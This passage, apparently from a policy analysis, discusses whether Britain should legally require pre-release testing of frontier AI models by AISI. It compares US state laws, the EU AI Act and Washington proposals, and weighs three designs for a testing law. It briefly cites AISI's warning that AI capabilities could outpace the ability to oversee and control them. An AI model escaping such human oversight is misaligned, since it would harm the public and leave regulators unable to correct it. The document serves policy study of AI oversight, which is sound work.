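The first gap makes several others harder to fill, because a regulator cannot fairly stop a model for being too dangerous until somebody has decided how much danger is too much. At present each developer sets its own limits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to set them instead, with advice from researchers, and to answer to Parliament for the decision.

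The committee thought no single law would be enough. It suggested five approaches that might all be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It recommended that the government publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

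Unlike a duty to submit models for testing, a duty to prevent harm would let a developer decide for itself how to keep its model safe, but the developer would have to defend that decision if something went wrong. It might ask for an AISI test so that it could show it had been careful. This would give developers a reason to cooperate without forcing them to, although a company confident in its own tests might not ask for one.

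Governments normally reply to Commons committees within two months, which in this case means by mid-January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer much sooner.

### Burnham's offer of 30 November

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of MPs who chair other committees. AISI had just warned him by letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

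- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

In the transcript of *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". An embedded expert could see how a company trains and uses its models, which AISI's testers cannot. Byrne asked whether developers would accept such principles, since Anthropic had recently removed much of the evidence from METR's report. Burnham replied that people in the industry were themselves saying somebody needed to intervene.

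He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a duty to submit models. The Budget had put another £500m into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services. This money could give developers more reason to take part by making AISI's tests more useful to them, but it adds no penalty for refusing.

Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. The leaders meet in Manchester in November 2027, but Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a compact could cover the countries where companies build most of the leading models. But both governments would have to agree to it, and it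 would probably need national laws to put it into effect.

### Whether developers should believe the threat

Labour won a large majority in 2024, so it probably has the votes to pass a testing law. But it has published no bill and set no deadline for one. Newspaper publishers faced much more specific threats than this for decades, and no government carried them out.

A developer might therefore think that one refusal raises the chance of a British testing law by only two percentage points. If the law would cost it $500m, the expected loss is $10m. That is far less than the $190m OpenAI might lose from a two-week delay in the previous section's example. Both figures are invented, but the threat of a law would have to become much stronger before it outweighed the loss from a delay.

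It could do so quickly. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If a serious attack occurred that AISI might have predicted by testing a model it had not been allowed to test, ministers would have both a reason to legislate and public support.

### What the American states and the EU require

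Developers also have to consider the laws of larger markets.

| Law or code | Starts | What it requires of the largest developers | Does it compel outside testing before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
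| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Not routinely, but officials can demand access |
| EU code of practice | July 2025, voluntary | Follow detailed methods for complying with the Act | Usually, for companies that sign |

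California's law supports voluntary testing indirectly by requiring large developers to disclose, when they release a new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer can report that none did, but customers and journalists will then know. British ministers refuse to give the same information about AISI's involvement.

New York's penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1m (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Bad publicity is likely to matter more to a developer than the fine.

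Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures. But a developer may release several models between audits, so audits can't replace testing each model.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. Under Article 92, the European Commission can demand access to a model to investigate such risks or check compliance, and can appoint outside experts to test it. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m,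 whichever is higher, and the Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could start imposing them.

The code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta declined, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

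Meta's refusal to sign the European code had less effect than Northern & Shell's exit from the press regulator, because Meta still has to obey the AI Act. Meta must show compliance another way, and the Commission can demand access to its models if it is not satisfied. The code therefore works much like British advertising regulation, with a public authority backing voluntary rules. It is too recent for anyone to know how the Commission will treat a developer that resists.

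### Proposals in Washington

American federal law does not require pre-deployment testing. President Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out a licensing system, and the White House Accord that followed in September is voluntary.

In November, Dario Amodei proposed a stricter regime in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his plan, Congress would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

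Sacks objects that large companies can afford rules that would drive smaller rivals out of business. A law could address much of this objection by covering only companies above a high threshold of revenue or computing power, as the state laws do. Anthropic would still gain if the law slowed its closest competitors. But that is also a good reason to have a law, because a company may accept a delay only if its rivals must accept it too.

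Anthropic's private proposals were more cautious. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

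Requiring officials to prove imminent catastrophe would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but they could rarely prove it before a model's release. Tests can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but not that somebody is about to carry one out.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign any bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Voters who dislike AI companies may care more about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots than about testing, so Congress could pass a popular AI law that does little for CAISI.

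### Three ways to write a testing law

| Design | What the state could do | Effect on voluntary testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give access | Demand any frontier model before release | Replaces consent to testing, but leaves the findings advisory | A developer can submit the model and ignore the results |
| Power to delay release | Hold a model back until the developer fixes a problem | Makes the test part of a decision on whether to allow release | Needs an agreed level of unacceptable risk |
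| Legal backstop | Demand a model after the developer has refused AISI | Keeps voluntary testing as the normal route | Works only if somebody reports refusals and the authority acts |

**A duty to give access** would be the simplest law. Parliament could enforce it by banning the sale in Britain of any frontier model that AISI had not been able to test. But suppose Britain provides 4% of OpenAI's $50bn annual revenue, or $2bn, and a new model would raise that $2bn by 10%, or $200m a year. Launching in Britain two weeks later than everywhere else would cost OpenAI only about $8m. AISI would get its test before the British release, but criminals abroad could already be using the model against British targets.

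A ban on sales would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, the one model AISI is publicly known to have lost access to, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The duty would have to apply to every frontier model made by a company that does business in Britain, wherever the company released it. Parliament could back this with fines based on worldwide revenue. The Online Safety Act 2023 allows fines of up to 10%, which for OpenAI would mean a maximum of about $5bn.

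Britain still could not make a developer break American law. If Washington prohibited a company from sharing a model, the company would almost certainly obey its own government over Britain's. The duty would help more with an informal request like the one in September 2026. A developer could then tell the White House that withholding a model from AISI would be illegal and expensive, whereas in September it could comply with the request without penalty.

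**A power to delay release** would let a regulator act when a developer takes part in testing but ignores the findings. It would be the hardest power to use well, because test results are uncertain and each week of unnecessary delay could cost a company tens of millions of dollars. Developers would challenge decisions in court, as the Takeover Panel feared companies would do during takeover bids. A short delay for a named problem, with a quick appeal to an expert panel, would be easier to defend than an open-ended ban.

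AISI's supporters disagree about who should hold this power. ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute prefers to keep it as a trusted technical body without regulatory functions. The Institute suggests that a new regulator may eventually be needed, and that ministers could hold powers until then. Separating testing from regulation seems wiser, because developers would have more reason to talk openly to testers who could not punish them. But the separation would never be complete, because the testers would have to pass serious findings to the regulator.

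**A legal backstop** would let a regulator demand access to a model only if the developer refused it to AISI or gave AISI too little time. This design is the closest to what has worked in British advertising and medicines, and it would be the least burdensome if developers continued to cooperate. It could fail if the regulator had no criteria for stepping in, as was the case in medicines, or if AISI hesitated to report a developer whose next model it wanted to see.

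Parliament could reduce both problems by writing the trigger into the law. Developers would have to tell the regulator about each new frontier model, and AISI would have to state whether it had received the model early enough to test it. A missing test would then start the process automatically, so AISI would not have to complain. Of the three designs, this one would add the most pressure with the least disruption, though it would not stop a release that AISI thought dangerous.

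### The case for staying voluntary

Laws are slow, and AI models improve quickly. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before it passed. Those rules took effect more than four years after the proposal. AISI, by contrast, could change its tests in a week. A government witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology is going (UK Parliament).

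There is also no consensus on what a law should require. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. If Parliament wrote today's tests into statute, developers might spend their time passing tests that had become outdated.

A law could damage developers' candour, which may be the most valuable thing it puts at risk. Developers have given AISI models without safeguards and unusually deep access to their systems. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the statute listed. Peer inspectors at American nuclear plants relied on confidentiality for similar reasons. AISI also recruits people with rare skills, some of whom might not want to become enforcement officers.

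These arguments are good ones against a detailed statute but weaker against a basic right of access. Parliament could set out who must provide a model and when, and leave the tests to AISI. The nuclear inspectors worked alongside a regulator with legal powers for decades, and their members still shared information with them. That regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant when private criticism failed.

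Voluntary cooperation has not always produced candour either. Anthropic broke no rule when it withheld a model from AISI and removed most of METR's best evidence from a published report. A legal backstop would make little difference to developers that already cooperate fully, unless they planned to stop.

Ministers may also want to wait because a British law could annoy Washington, which restored AISI's access in October and could object again. That risk is a reason to draft the law narrowly and discuss it with the Americans first. But if Britain forgoes the power to demand models in order to keep receiving them, its access will still depend on what Washington and the developers decide.
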